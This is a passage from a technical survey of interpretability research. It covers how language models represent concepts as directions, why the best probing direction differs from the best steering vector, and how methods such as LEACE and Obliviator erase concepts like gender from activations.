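This objection undermines the steering evidence as well as the perpendicularity results. A steering vector built with the causal inner product leaves another concept unchanged exactly when the two concepts are perpendicular under that inner product. If concepts are perpendicular by default, the unchanged odds of "King" over "king" are weak evidence. But the objection doesn't affect the proofs, and it doesn't explain why left-out word pairs lined up with the rest of their concept, because those pairs were compared with 100,000 random pairs.

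Golechha and colleagues also point out that the method only handles concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. It isn't clear which pair would define truthfulness or sycophancy. One pair can also fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and rank in a deck of cards.

### What a claim about a representation has to specify

Yao and colleagues attribute disputes like this to incomplete claims. They argue that a complete claim has four parts: an object, such as a displacement or a measuring rule; a procedure that produces the object from activations; a predicate, which is the property we claim the object has; and a group of transformations, which are the changes to the activations that count only as changes of description. If we apply one of these transformations, the object should change in the matching way and the predicate should stay true.

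In the claim that the mean difference for praise in the toy layer has length 5, the object is a displacement, the procedure is to subtract one average from another, and the predicate is "has length 5". Doubling the first coordinate changes the length to 7.2, so the claim holds only if the group excludes stretches. The claim that "wonderful" shifts both nouns by the same amount still holds after the doubling, because both shifts become (6, 4). The two shifts would stay equal under any linear transformation.

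Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the largest group that leaves them unchanged:

| Quantity | Rotations, reflections and shifts | Scaling all axes equally | Stretching axes separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (the number of dimensions the centred activations span) | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two displacements | Same | Same | Changes |
| Norm (length) of a displacement | Same | Changes | Changes |

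Subspace containment behaves like rank. Nearest neighbours, the main directions of variance, and estimates of dimension that weight high-variance directions more heavily all behave like the cosine. Steering strength and the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimises behave like the norm.

An analysis with several steps is usually only as general as its most restrictive step. If a researcher computes a mean difference, compares it with another by cosine similarity and then uses its norm to set the steering strength, the final claim is guaranteed to hold only under rotations, reflections and shifts of the activation space. An analysis can also treat one vector as two kinds of object. A well-known study of refusal used the same mean difference as a displacement and as a line, although its length matters only for the displacement.

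Some methods do part of the conversion explicitly. Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al., 2023), a method for making a model's answers more truthful, can steer with a probe's direction. It sets the direction's length to 1, then multiplies it by how widely the activations vary along that direction. Because of this multiplication, the push doubles if all the activations double in size, so it stays in proportion to them. The method still depends on the ordinary dot product to treat the probe's direction as a displacement.

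One objection is that all this narrows conclusions for little benefit, and that researchers could simply allow only rotations, reflections and shifts. Yao and colleagues reply that the network's design doesn't always permit that restriction. In attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, each token has a "query" and a "key", and the network uses only the dot product of a query with a key. In a standard attention layer, we could transform all the keys by any invertible matrix and all the queries by its inverse transpose without changing any output. So the cosine between two keys isn't determined by what the model computes, and a method that discards stored keys by cosine could discard different tokens in two networks that behave identically. This reply is good for keys and queries, but it has less force for most probing and steering, which use the running total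 that passes between layers. Transforming the keys and queries doesn't change that total, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there.

Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people actually have. Yao and colleagues agree, but they say this fact is specific to those weights and the training run that produced them. A broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. An engineer who wants to steer one model may need only the narrower fact.

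They also consider the complaint that their framework only relabels assumptions that researchers already make. They answer with the example of the dispute between Park and Golechha, which becomes more precise once the geometry is explicit. The dispute is then about which inner product the claim of perpendicularity relies on, and what supports that choice.

### Storing a concept and reading it

Elhage and colleagues argued that if a network stores a concept as a direction, the next layer can read it in one step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that being stored linearly and being readable linearly are separate assumptions. Linear representation is the weighted sum from the strong form of the hypothesis, *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, where *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *aᵢ* is the vector that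 stores it. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe *bᵢ* whose score is within a small error *ε* of *zᵢ*.

The probe's score is the sum of *zⱼ*(*bᵢ*·*aⱼ*) over all features *j*. For the score to be close to *zᵢ*, *bᵢ*·*aᵢ* has to be close to 1, and *bᵢ*·*aⱼ* has to be close to 0 for the other features. The storing vectors don't need to be perpendicular. In the example of gender and language, the storing vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) are 135° apart and the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, yet each probe's score equals the value of its own concept and doesn't depend on the other.

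Storing features takes more dimensions if linear probes must be able to read them. Suppose there are *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. If any method of decoding is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Of all the sets of feature strengths that reproduce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size, which is a nonlinear operation.

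Garg and colleagues prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for linear probes to read *m* features when *k* are active, and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. The *k*² comes from interference, because as many as *k* small errors can add together in one probe's score. To keep the total below *ε*, each error has to be smaller than *ε*/*k*. Fitting *m* directions into a space with overlaps below *μ* takes about (log *m*)/*μ*² dimensions, and setting *μ* = *ε*/*k* gives (*k*² log *m*)/*ε*².

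That argument uses the same vector for storing and reading, but the lower bound must also rule out every other arrangement. Garg and colleagues put all the products *bᵢ*·*aⱼ* in a table and show that if the space is too small, some probe responds noticeably to at least 2*k* wrong features. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so an input with those *k* features active produces a large false score.

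For a million features with 10 active at once, the formula for unrestricted decoding gives about 115 dimensions, and the upper bound for linear probes gives about 1,380. With 20 active, the first number roughly doubles to 216, and the second quadruples to about 5,530. These figures leave out the constants, so only the comparison is informative. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probes doesn't improve the growth rate. With either kind of decoding, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition remains possible even if every feature has to be linearly readable.

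Garg and colleagues also show how much the vector that stores a feature can differ from the probe that reads it. Their example uses many nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1: one vector *cᵢ* for each feature, plus two extra ones, *a*\* and *b*\*. The network stores feature *i* as *cᵢ* + 3*a*\*, and the probe for it is *cᵢ* + 3*b*\*. Because *a*\* and *b*\* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every *cᵢ*, they hardly affect the scores, and every probe works. Yet the cosine between a feature's probe and its storing vector is only about 0.1, while the cosine between the storing vectors of two different features is about 0.9. Someone who judged by cosine could wrongly conclude that every probe had failed and that all the concepts were nearly identical.

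This construction needs long vectors. The probes and the vectors that store features are both about 3.2 long. If neither could be longer than about 1, a working probe would have to point in nearly the same direction as the vector that stores its feature. The proof shows that this construction is possible but gives no evidence that trained networks use it. Sparse autoencoders do, however, learn two vectors for each feature, one to detect it and one to rebuild the activation, and researchers have been unsure which is the feature's "true" direction. On this account, both can be the feature's directions, even if they differ.

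A low cosine similarity between a probe's direction and a steering vector doesn't prove that either is wrong. A better test, used in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), is to probe and steer with the same vector and measure how well it works for each.

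## Why does the best direction for detecting a concept not steer it best?

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, began with the assumption that the same vector can be used to detect a concept and to steer it. In the honesty example that Wehner and colleagues adapt from them, this "reading vector" comes from the differences between the model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to be dishonest.

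*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes Zou and colleagues' vector as a principal component of the differences. Let *dᵢ* be the activation for the honest version of input *i* minus the activation for the dishonest version. In its simplest form, the first principal component is the arrow *u* of length one for which the sum of (*u*·*dᵢ*)² is largest. In the toy layer, both praised nouns differ from their plain versions by (3, 4), so *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as the mean difference. But if one pair differs by (1, 5) and another by (1, −5), the mean difference is (1, 0) and the principal component is (0, 1). The calculation finds the direction in which the differences are largest, even if they have opposite signs, and that direction might not represent honesty.

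The more common mean difference has its own rival, because a different direction usually detects the concept better.

### Two directions from the same data

A good probe gives the two groups scores that are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. If the probe's weights are *w* and the mean difference is Δ, the gap between the average scores is *w*·Δ. The variance of the scores inside a group is *w*ᵀΣ*w*, where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much each coordinate varies, and how the coordinates vary together, among activations with the same label. The Fisher discriminant is the *w* that maximises (*w*·Δ)²/(*w*ᵀΣ*w*).

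To find it, let *R* be the square root of Σ, so that *RR* = Σ, and let *u* = *Rw*. The ratio becomes (*u*·*R*⁻¹Δ)²/(*u*·*u*), which is largest when *u* is parallel to *R*⁻¹Δ. Converting back gives *w* = Σ⁻¹Δ. The Fisher discriminant is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance. This multiplication shrinks the coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. If both groups are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, no score separates them better.

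Steering adds a displacement *δ* to the activations. Of all the displacements that raise the Fisher score by a given amount, we might want the one that is least unusual given how the activations normally vary, meaning the *δ* with the smallest *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*. That displacement is parallel to Σ*w*. Since the best probe is *w* = Σ⁻¹Δ, Σ*w* is just the mean difference Δ.

For example, suppose positive reviews differ from negative ones by (4, 1) on average. Within each group, the two coordinates vary independently. The first has a standard deviation of 4, because it also depends on topic and length, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

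| | Mean difference | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (4, 1) | (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4) |
| AUROC as a probe | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Where a push of length 4.12 from (0, 0) ends | (4, 1) | (0.26, 4.12) |

The two directions are 72° apart. The push along the mean difference moves the average negative review, at (0, 0), exactly to the average positive review. The same push along the Fisher discriminant moves the first coordinate 6% of the way to the positive average and the second more than six standard deviations past it.

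The effect on the output depends on which coordinates the later layers use. The mean difference steers about 16 times as strongly as the Fisher discriminant if they use only the first coordinate, but the Fisher discriminant steers about four times as strongly if they use only the second. The covariance explains why the two directions differ, but it doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers better.

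Suppose every positive review in this example is a negative one shifted by exactly (4, 1). The concept is then a direction in the strictest sense, but the best probe and the best steering vector still differ. A difference between them therefore isn't evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

There are other possible reasons for a gap. The probe might have picked up a correlate of the label, the later layers might not use the information, or the concept might not be a direction. These explanations lead us to expect different results:

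| Explanation | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated variation tilts the probe away from the mean difference | The mean difference steers well where the probe steers badly |
| The probe reads a correlate of the label | The mean difference can fail too, and other texts or labels change the result |
| Later layers don't use the information | Neither adding nor removing the direction changes the behaviour |
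| The concept is not a direction | A fixed vector works from some starting points but not others, and a push that depends on the activation works better |

### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering at many points between the two directions in three open-weight models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness data were true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews.

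Their directions have the form (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ, where *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* adjusts strongly for the covariance, and a very large one leaves just the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, *λ* = 4 gives a direction about halfway between these extremes. In real layers, *λ* has to be above zero anyway, because the researchers had fewer examples than the layers' thousands of dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. They expressed *λ* in multiples of *τ*, the average within-class variance per dimension.

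A direction can seem to steer better simply because it disrupts the model more. To control for this, the researchers compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions by the same amount on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the rise in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and for sentiment as the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

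In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near *λ* = *τ*, where AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*. For truthfulness, the direction at *λ* = *τ* had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The contrast was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference detected truthfulness barely better than guessing (0.60) but still steered the model.

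The pattern was less clear for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better on held-out reviews. Much of this advantage came from the choice of texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the researchers used the same short text for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Detection and steering still worked best in different parts of the range in all six combinations.

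They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. The best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Their rule allowed the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 cases they didn't.

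To see whether the covariance could account for the gap, they assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. A direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, should then be its cosine with the mean difference times how much harder it can push for the same side effect. The probe directions had cosines of 0.25–0.46 and could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard. The formula reproduced the shape of the steering curve in every case, with correlations of 0.91–1.00, but was less accurate about the size of the effect. For sentiment in Qwen, it predicted that one intermediate direction would have 1.19 times the effect of the mean difference. The measured value was 1.51, so some other part of that push was also steering.

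So the covariance explains most of the truthfulness gap and only some of the sentiment results. The gap was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. For this concept, the probe steered Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the mean difference did.

Probes also usually transferred between models better than steering vectors did. The researchers fitted linear maps between the models' activation spaces on neutral text, then converted probes and steering vectors using the separate rule for each. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean-difference steering vector kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and lost more than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons.

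This is weaker evidence than 11 out of 12 suggests. The comparisons all involve the same three models. AUROC also has a ceiling, so a probe can lose a third of its separation and still keep about 85% of its above-chance score. On a scale without the ceiling, probes kept 65–79% and did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

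### When the mean difference fails too

Covariance can't explain a case in which the mean difference itself doesn't steer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report such a case in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, both a linear probe and the mean difference separated the two groups perfectly. But adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

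This vector had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction built from the model's output weights for words like "No" and "cannot" minus those for words like "The" and "Yes". A second detector, built from the output weights for cautious and confident opening words, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, which is above the chance level of about 0.02 but still tiny.

The choice of labels may explain much of the failure. The mean difference contrasted invented things with real ones, but the researchers wanted to change whether Gemma refuses to answer. Gemma makes up an answer for about 70% of the invented things, so moving an activation toward them could produce more made-up answers even if the steering worked as intended. Contrasting refusals with made-up answers to the same kind of question would be a fairer test.

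Galeone and colleagues also looked for signs that the model doesn't use the information. When they removed the component along a detector from the "Norlandia" activation near the output, the model's next-token prediction hardly changed. This suggests that the last step makes little use of that component, but earlier layers could already have used it.

They proposed turning the second detector 15° towards the refusal direction. Steering with this new direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler inventions. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. However, these figures compare steering with no steering. In a smaller test at one strength, every angle from 0° to 90° produced refusals on 80–90% of 20 invented things, so the data don't show that the rotation helped. The title also overstates the failure, since the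 unrotated second detector had already reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

The angle between a detector and a control direction predicted behaviour poorly. Its cosine was 0.12–0.20 in all four models tested, yet the small Gemma model usually made up answers while Llama-3.2-1B always refused. The Gemma model also had no single detection direction to measure the angle from, because its two detectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.11) and both separated invented from real things almost perfectly.

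Predicting whether an answer will be correct raises a similar problem, because many things correlate with correctness. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well. The probe must pick up more than the question's difficulty, since it also ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question 74% of the time. But steering along directions derived from probes didn't improve the answers.

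### Errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 10,178 questions and labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right at least 60% of the time and the answer was longer than 200 tokens. Nearly all wrong answers were that long.

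A probe was only modestly successful at separating overthinking from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and its balanced accuracy was 62.3%. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, scored 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 versions of steering, including mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. No version reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in detail, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect. The same code also steered refusal successfully.

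Covariance alone can't explain this result, because the mean difference and the probe weights both failed. The later layers don't seem to ignore the direction either. When Liu removed the overthinking direction at one layer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Pushing every question along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

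Liu proposes that the signal for overthinking is entangled with computations the model needs for the task. A probe could still detect the signal, but steering along its direction would also disturb those computations. Liu acknowledges that the data fit another explanation equally well, which is that the direction is itself necessary for correct reasoning.

Timing may also matter. A probe on the activation at the end of the question, before the model began answering, reached only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal mostly appears while the model is answering, so a vector taken from finished answers may record a mistake instead of its cause. Liu also tried vectors from the end of the question, and they didn't help either.

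Steering toward correctness has a more basic difficulty. Making a review more positive takes roughly the same change every time, but the correct option is "B" for one question and "D" for the next. A fixed vector can correct both only if the errors have a common cause that the vector removes. Steering could therefore fail even if the model represented overthinking perfectly along one direction.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

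A probe can be a poor steering vector, but not every vector far from the best steering direction fails. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that very different vectors can have similar effects. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a Stanford professor's endorsement of a wrong answer, and tried to steer the models towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning.

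They built the vector in four ways. Two were mean differences, one from the model's own reasoning and one from templated examples. An optimiser produced the other two by adjusting the vector until the model was likely to produce a chosen text. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, each vector raised the share of answers in which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue by 24–28 percentage points. Yet the cosines between the optimised vectors and the mean differences were no larger than 0.04.

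However, the cosines and the large effects come from different datasets. The researchers measured the cosines on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the first mean difference raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Two vectors with almost no effect can easily be perpendicular, so cosines from MMLU would be stronger evidence.

Mathematically, it is unsurprising that very different vectors can steer the same behaviour. If a behaviour depends on the sum of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes it equally, although the two vectors are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors can share the component that affects the behaviour and differ in everything else.

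Steering worked reliably in only one of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. In Gemma-3 4B, the effect was close to zero on every dataset, and in Qwen-3.5 9B it was small and depended on the cue. Even in Gemma-3 12B, steering could change many answers in opposite directions, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. On GPQA, steering with the first mean difference made the model start mentioning the cue in 22% of answers and stop mentioning it in 16%.

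A vector's effect depended much more on the dataset or cue it was applied to than on the one it came from. Vectors from one dataset or cue worked about as well on another as vectors made for it. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. Shared measurement noise explained some of the first correlation, which remained substantial after controlling for that noise. So failures to steer were often due to the model and the questions, and a better vector might not have helped.

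A probe's accuracy also did not predict where steering would work. For each vector, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer where a probe best detected mentions of the cue. But across the four cues on GPQA, the probe's accuracy had no relationship with the steering effect in any of the models.

Others have found steering similarly unreliable. In a review of earlier work, Liu cites Da Silva and colleagues (2025), who found large differences in steering across 36 models, and Braun and colleagues (2025), who found concepts they couldn't steer at any layer.

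By contrast, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) report broad success with plain mean differences in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and computed a vector for each pair in six models. The vectors almost perfectly separated stories in languages that were not used to compute them. For every pair, they also found at least one real example in chats or web text that a language model confirmed. At the best layer and strength, the average steering score was 1.18–1.27 out of 2, on a scale combining expression of the concept, relevance and fluency.

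This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the mean difference isn't the best detector, since it can still be a good one. The matched stories probably help too, because each pair shares a setting and differs mainly in the concept, so the vector picks up fewer correlates of the concept.

Scherbakov and colleagues also found that vectors for the same concept can differ because they were computed from too little data. With eight stories on each side, the vectors detected their concepts well, with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93, but two vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93. A probe and a steering vector computed from small samples could therefore have a large angle between them even if both methods were estimating the same direction.

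### Is the concept a direction at all?

These experiments provide little evidence about whether the concepts are directions. Sadeghi and Becker tested their formula with small pushes, and almost any smooth behaviour responds linearly to a small enough push, so the formula's accuracy is weak evidence that truthfulness is a direction. Even if a concept lay on a circle, a short step along it would be nearly straight. They found the same separation between detection and steering when they checked side effects with pushes up to four times as large, but they didn't test whether the same vector works equally well from different starting points.

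Of the studies here, only Liu's directly compares fixed pushes with one that depends on the activation. A small non-linear network, trained to move overthinking activations towards correct ones, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Some of the gain may be luck, since Liu tested many interventions and the p-value was 0.025. We would expect such a gain if the concept were curved, but also if it were straight and entangled with other computations, because a non-linear push can adapt to whatever else is in the activation.

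To tell those two explanations apart, we would need to know each input's position on the concept, as we do with the days of the week. We could then check whether the push that works changes with that position or with unrelated features of the input. Truthfulness and overthinking have only two labels each, so they can't be used for this test.

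## What remains after a concept is erased from activations?

If a concept is a single direction, removing that direction should prevent any classifier from detecting the concept, so erasure is another way to test a concept's shape. In experiments, linear classifiers usually fail after erasure, but more flexible ones often still succeed. This could mean that the concept has a different shape, but it could also come from the data or from information that the network never uses.

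### Making every linear classifier fail

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when the class averages are equal. The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that equal averages imply guardedness. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at that class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average, the classifier can't do better than it would if every input were at that point, where it could only make a constant guess.

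The other half uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If a constant guess is already the best linear classifier, no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss in the weights must be zero at that guess. For each class, this slope is the class's frequency times the difference between the overall average activation and the class's average activation. It is zero only if the two averages are equal. They are equal for every class exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

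Many transformations achieve this, and the LEACE eraser is the one that changes the activations least. Let *μ* be the overall average activation and *W* the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. The eraser is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

and it works in three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract *μ* and multiply by *W*, so that the activations vary equally in every direction.
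2. Project: find the directions in the whitened space that covary with the labels. The matrix *P* keeps only the part of the activation that lies along them.
3. Unwhiten: multiply that part by *W*⁺, which undoes *W*, and subtract the result from the original activation.

With *k* classes, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. With two classes, the formula simplifies to *r*(*h*) = *h* − Δ(*w*·(*h* − *μ*))/(*w*·Δ), where Δ is the difference between the class means and *w* is the Fisher discriminant. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the best linear probe, *w*, and subtracts it along the mean-difference steering vector, Δ.

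In the earlier example of positive and negative reviews, Δ is (4, 1) and *w* is (0.25, 4), so *w*·Δ is 5. With equal numbers of each kind, *μ* is (2, 0.5). The average negative review, at (0, 0), scores −2.5 relative to *μ*, so the eraser moves it by half of Δ to (2, 0.5). The average positive review, at (4, 1), moves to the same point.

Subtracting each activation's component along Δ would also make the averages equal, but it would remove most of the variation in the first coordinate, which comes mainly from topic and length. In the example, this method keeps only 6% of the total variance, while LEACE keeps 63%. *LEACE* also proves that the same eraser makes the smallest change under every inner product, so the choice of eraser doesn't depend on how we scale the axes, unlike the angle between a probe and a steering vector.

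The guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the class averages may differ slightly from the estimates, so a linear probe can do a little better than chance. The researchers conjecture that no method can prevent every non-linear probe from recovering the concept without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

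### When another classifier is trained on the result

People who erase gender from activations often go on to train a classifier for another task, hoping that its predictions won't depend on gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) worked out when this hope is justified in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They use "log-linear guardedness" for the case where the model reading the activations is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

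If the erased concept (gender, for example) and the new task both have two classes, the protection extends to the new classifier's predictions, under a restriction on how the classifiers assign probabilities. The new classifier makes its prediction by thresholding one linear score. Anyone guessing gender from that prediction is therefore also using a thresholded linear score, and the erasure has already made such scores useless for guessing gender.

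With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, a concept might be present in two equally large clusters of activations, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent in two others, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. But the highest score from a four-class classifier with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. This is possible because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. A language model's final layer also compares many linear scores, so linear guardedness just before that layer doesn't guarantee that the predicted words are free of the concept.

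Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took the final activations of BERT, an older Google language model, and removed gender with RLACE, an earlier linear eraser. Ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions then revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a multiclass layer to expose gender through its predicted class, four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost perfectly. The loophole therefore exists in real activations, but the experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained only to predict professions would use it.

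They also point out that a small loss advantage can hide a large accuracy advantage. A classifier that always gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 51% is right every time, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. A researcher who accepts approximate guardedness because the loss is near the guessing level could miss the accuracy advantage.

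### Erasing against non-linear readers

To stop non-linear readers as well, an eraser has to make the activations statistically independent of the concept, so that their whole distribution, not just the average, is the same for every class. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which does this by minimising a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

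Ordinary covariance detects whether a linear function of the activation rises and falls with the label. HSIC also covers smooth non-linear functions, and adds up the squared covariances. Researchers can estimate it from *n* examples as trace(*KHLH*)/*n*², where *K* contains the similarity of every pair of activations, *L* contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and *H* subtracts averages. The result is large when similar activations tend to share a label. With a suitable similarity measure and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent.

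Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output dependent on the original activations and, if available, on the labels of a task to preserve. It then finds smooth functions of the output that do not covary with the unwanted concept but covary strongly with the information to keep. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Measuring accuracy after every round gives a curve of utility against erasure.

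Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios and on two sets of tweets, where the unwanted concept was race, labelled by dialect. They tried to recover the erased concept using neural networks with two hidden layers and support vector machines (SVMs) with a curved decision boundary, and reported the highest accuracy from ten attempts. With frozen BERT activations, these classifiers still scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher than always guessing the majority class after the best earlier method was applied. With a fine-tuned BERT, the gap was 12 to 14 points. Obliviator brought it close to zero.

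An attack can also fail because the attacker is hard to train. In one of their tests with a simpler eraser, the neural networks performed at chance while an SVM reached about 80%. Once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks matched the SVM. The concept had been there throughout, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that an eraser worked.

Fully erasing a concept with Obliviator also removes a lot of other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserved more of it with a simpler method. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a code *z*, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from *z* and the concept's label *c*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between *z* and *c*. Because the decoder receives the label separately, it can rebuild *h* even if *z* does not contain the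 label.

An ideal version of this method provably removes the concept and nothing else. If the code *z* is independent of the concept *c*, the information that *z* carries about the activation *h* is *H*(*h* | *c*) − *H*(*h* | *z*, *c*), where *H* measures uncertainty. The data fix the first term. The second term is zero when *h* can be reconstructed perfectly from *z* and *c*, so no other code independent of *c* can carry more information about *h*.

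The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, which is unlikely for gender and profession. In a simulation that violated this assumption, the method still erased the concept but gradually lost the information that overlapped with the concept.

On Bias in Bios, where always guessing "male" gives 53.7%, they compared the two methods at about the same level of gender leakage:

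| Source of activations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before erasure | After Obliviator | After reconstruction plus independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 81% | 56–61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-7B | about 57% | 85% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83% | 66–74% | 81% |

The ranges cover Obliviator's results without and with profession labels. The newer method didn't use those labels. Each result comes from the best of five training runs, so both methods look better than they would in a typical run.

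Even the newer method left some dependence on the erased concept. Simai and colleagues ran a permutation test, which compares the measured HSIC with its value after shuffling the labels. On the tweets, the test did not detect race in any of 20 samples of 1,000 examples each. With 5,000 examples per sample, it detected race in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. So whether a concept counts as erased can depend on how much data the test uses.

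### Steering with the decoder

The same decoder can steer the model, because it can rebuild an activation with a different concept label. Simai and colleagues first replaced the final activation of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, with the rebuilt one at every step of generation. The text became unusable, with a perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model) of 2,807 compared with 3.4 normally. Decoding with the original label did just as much damage, so the damage came from reconstruction error. They then kept the original activation and added only the difference between the two decoded versions, *d*(*z*, *c*′) − *d*(*z*, *c*), which mostly cancels the error.

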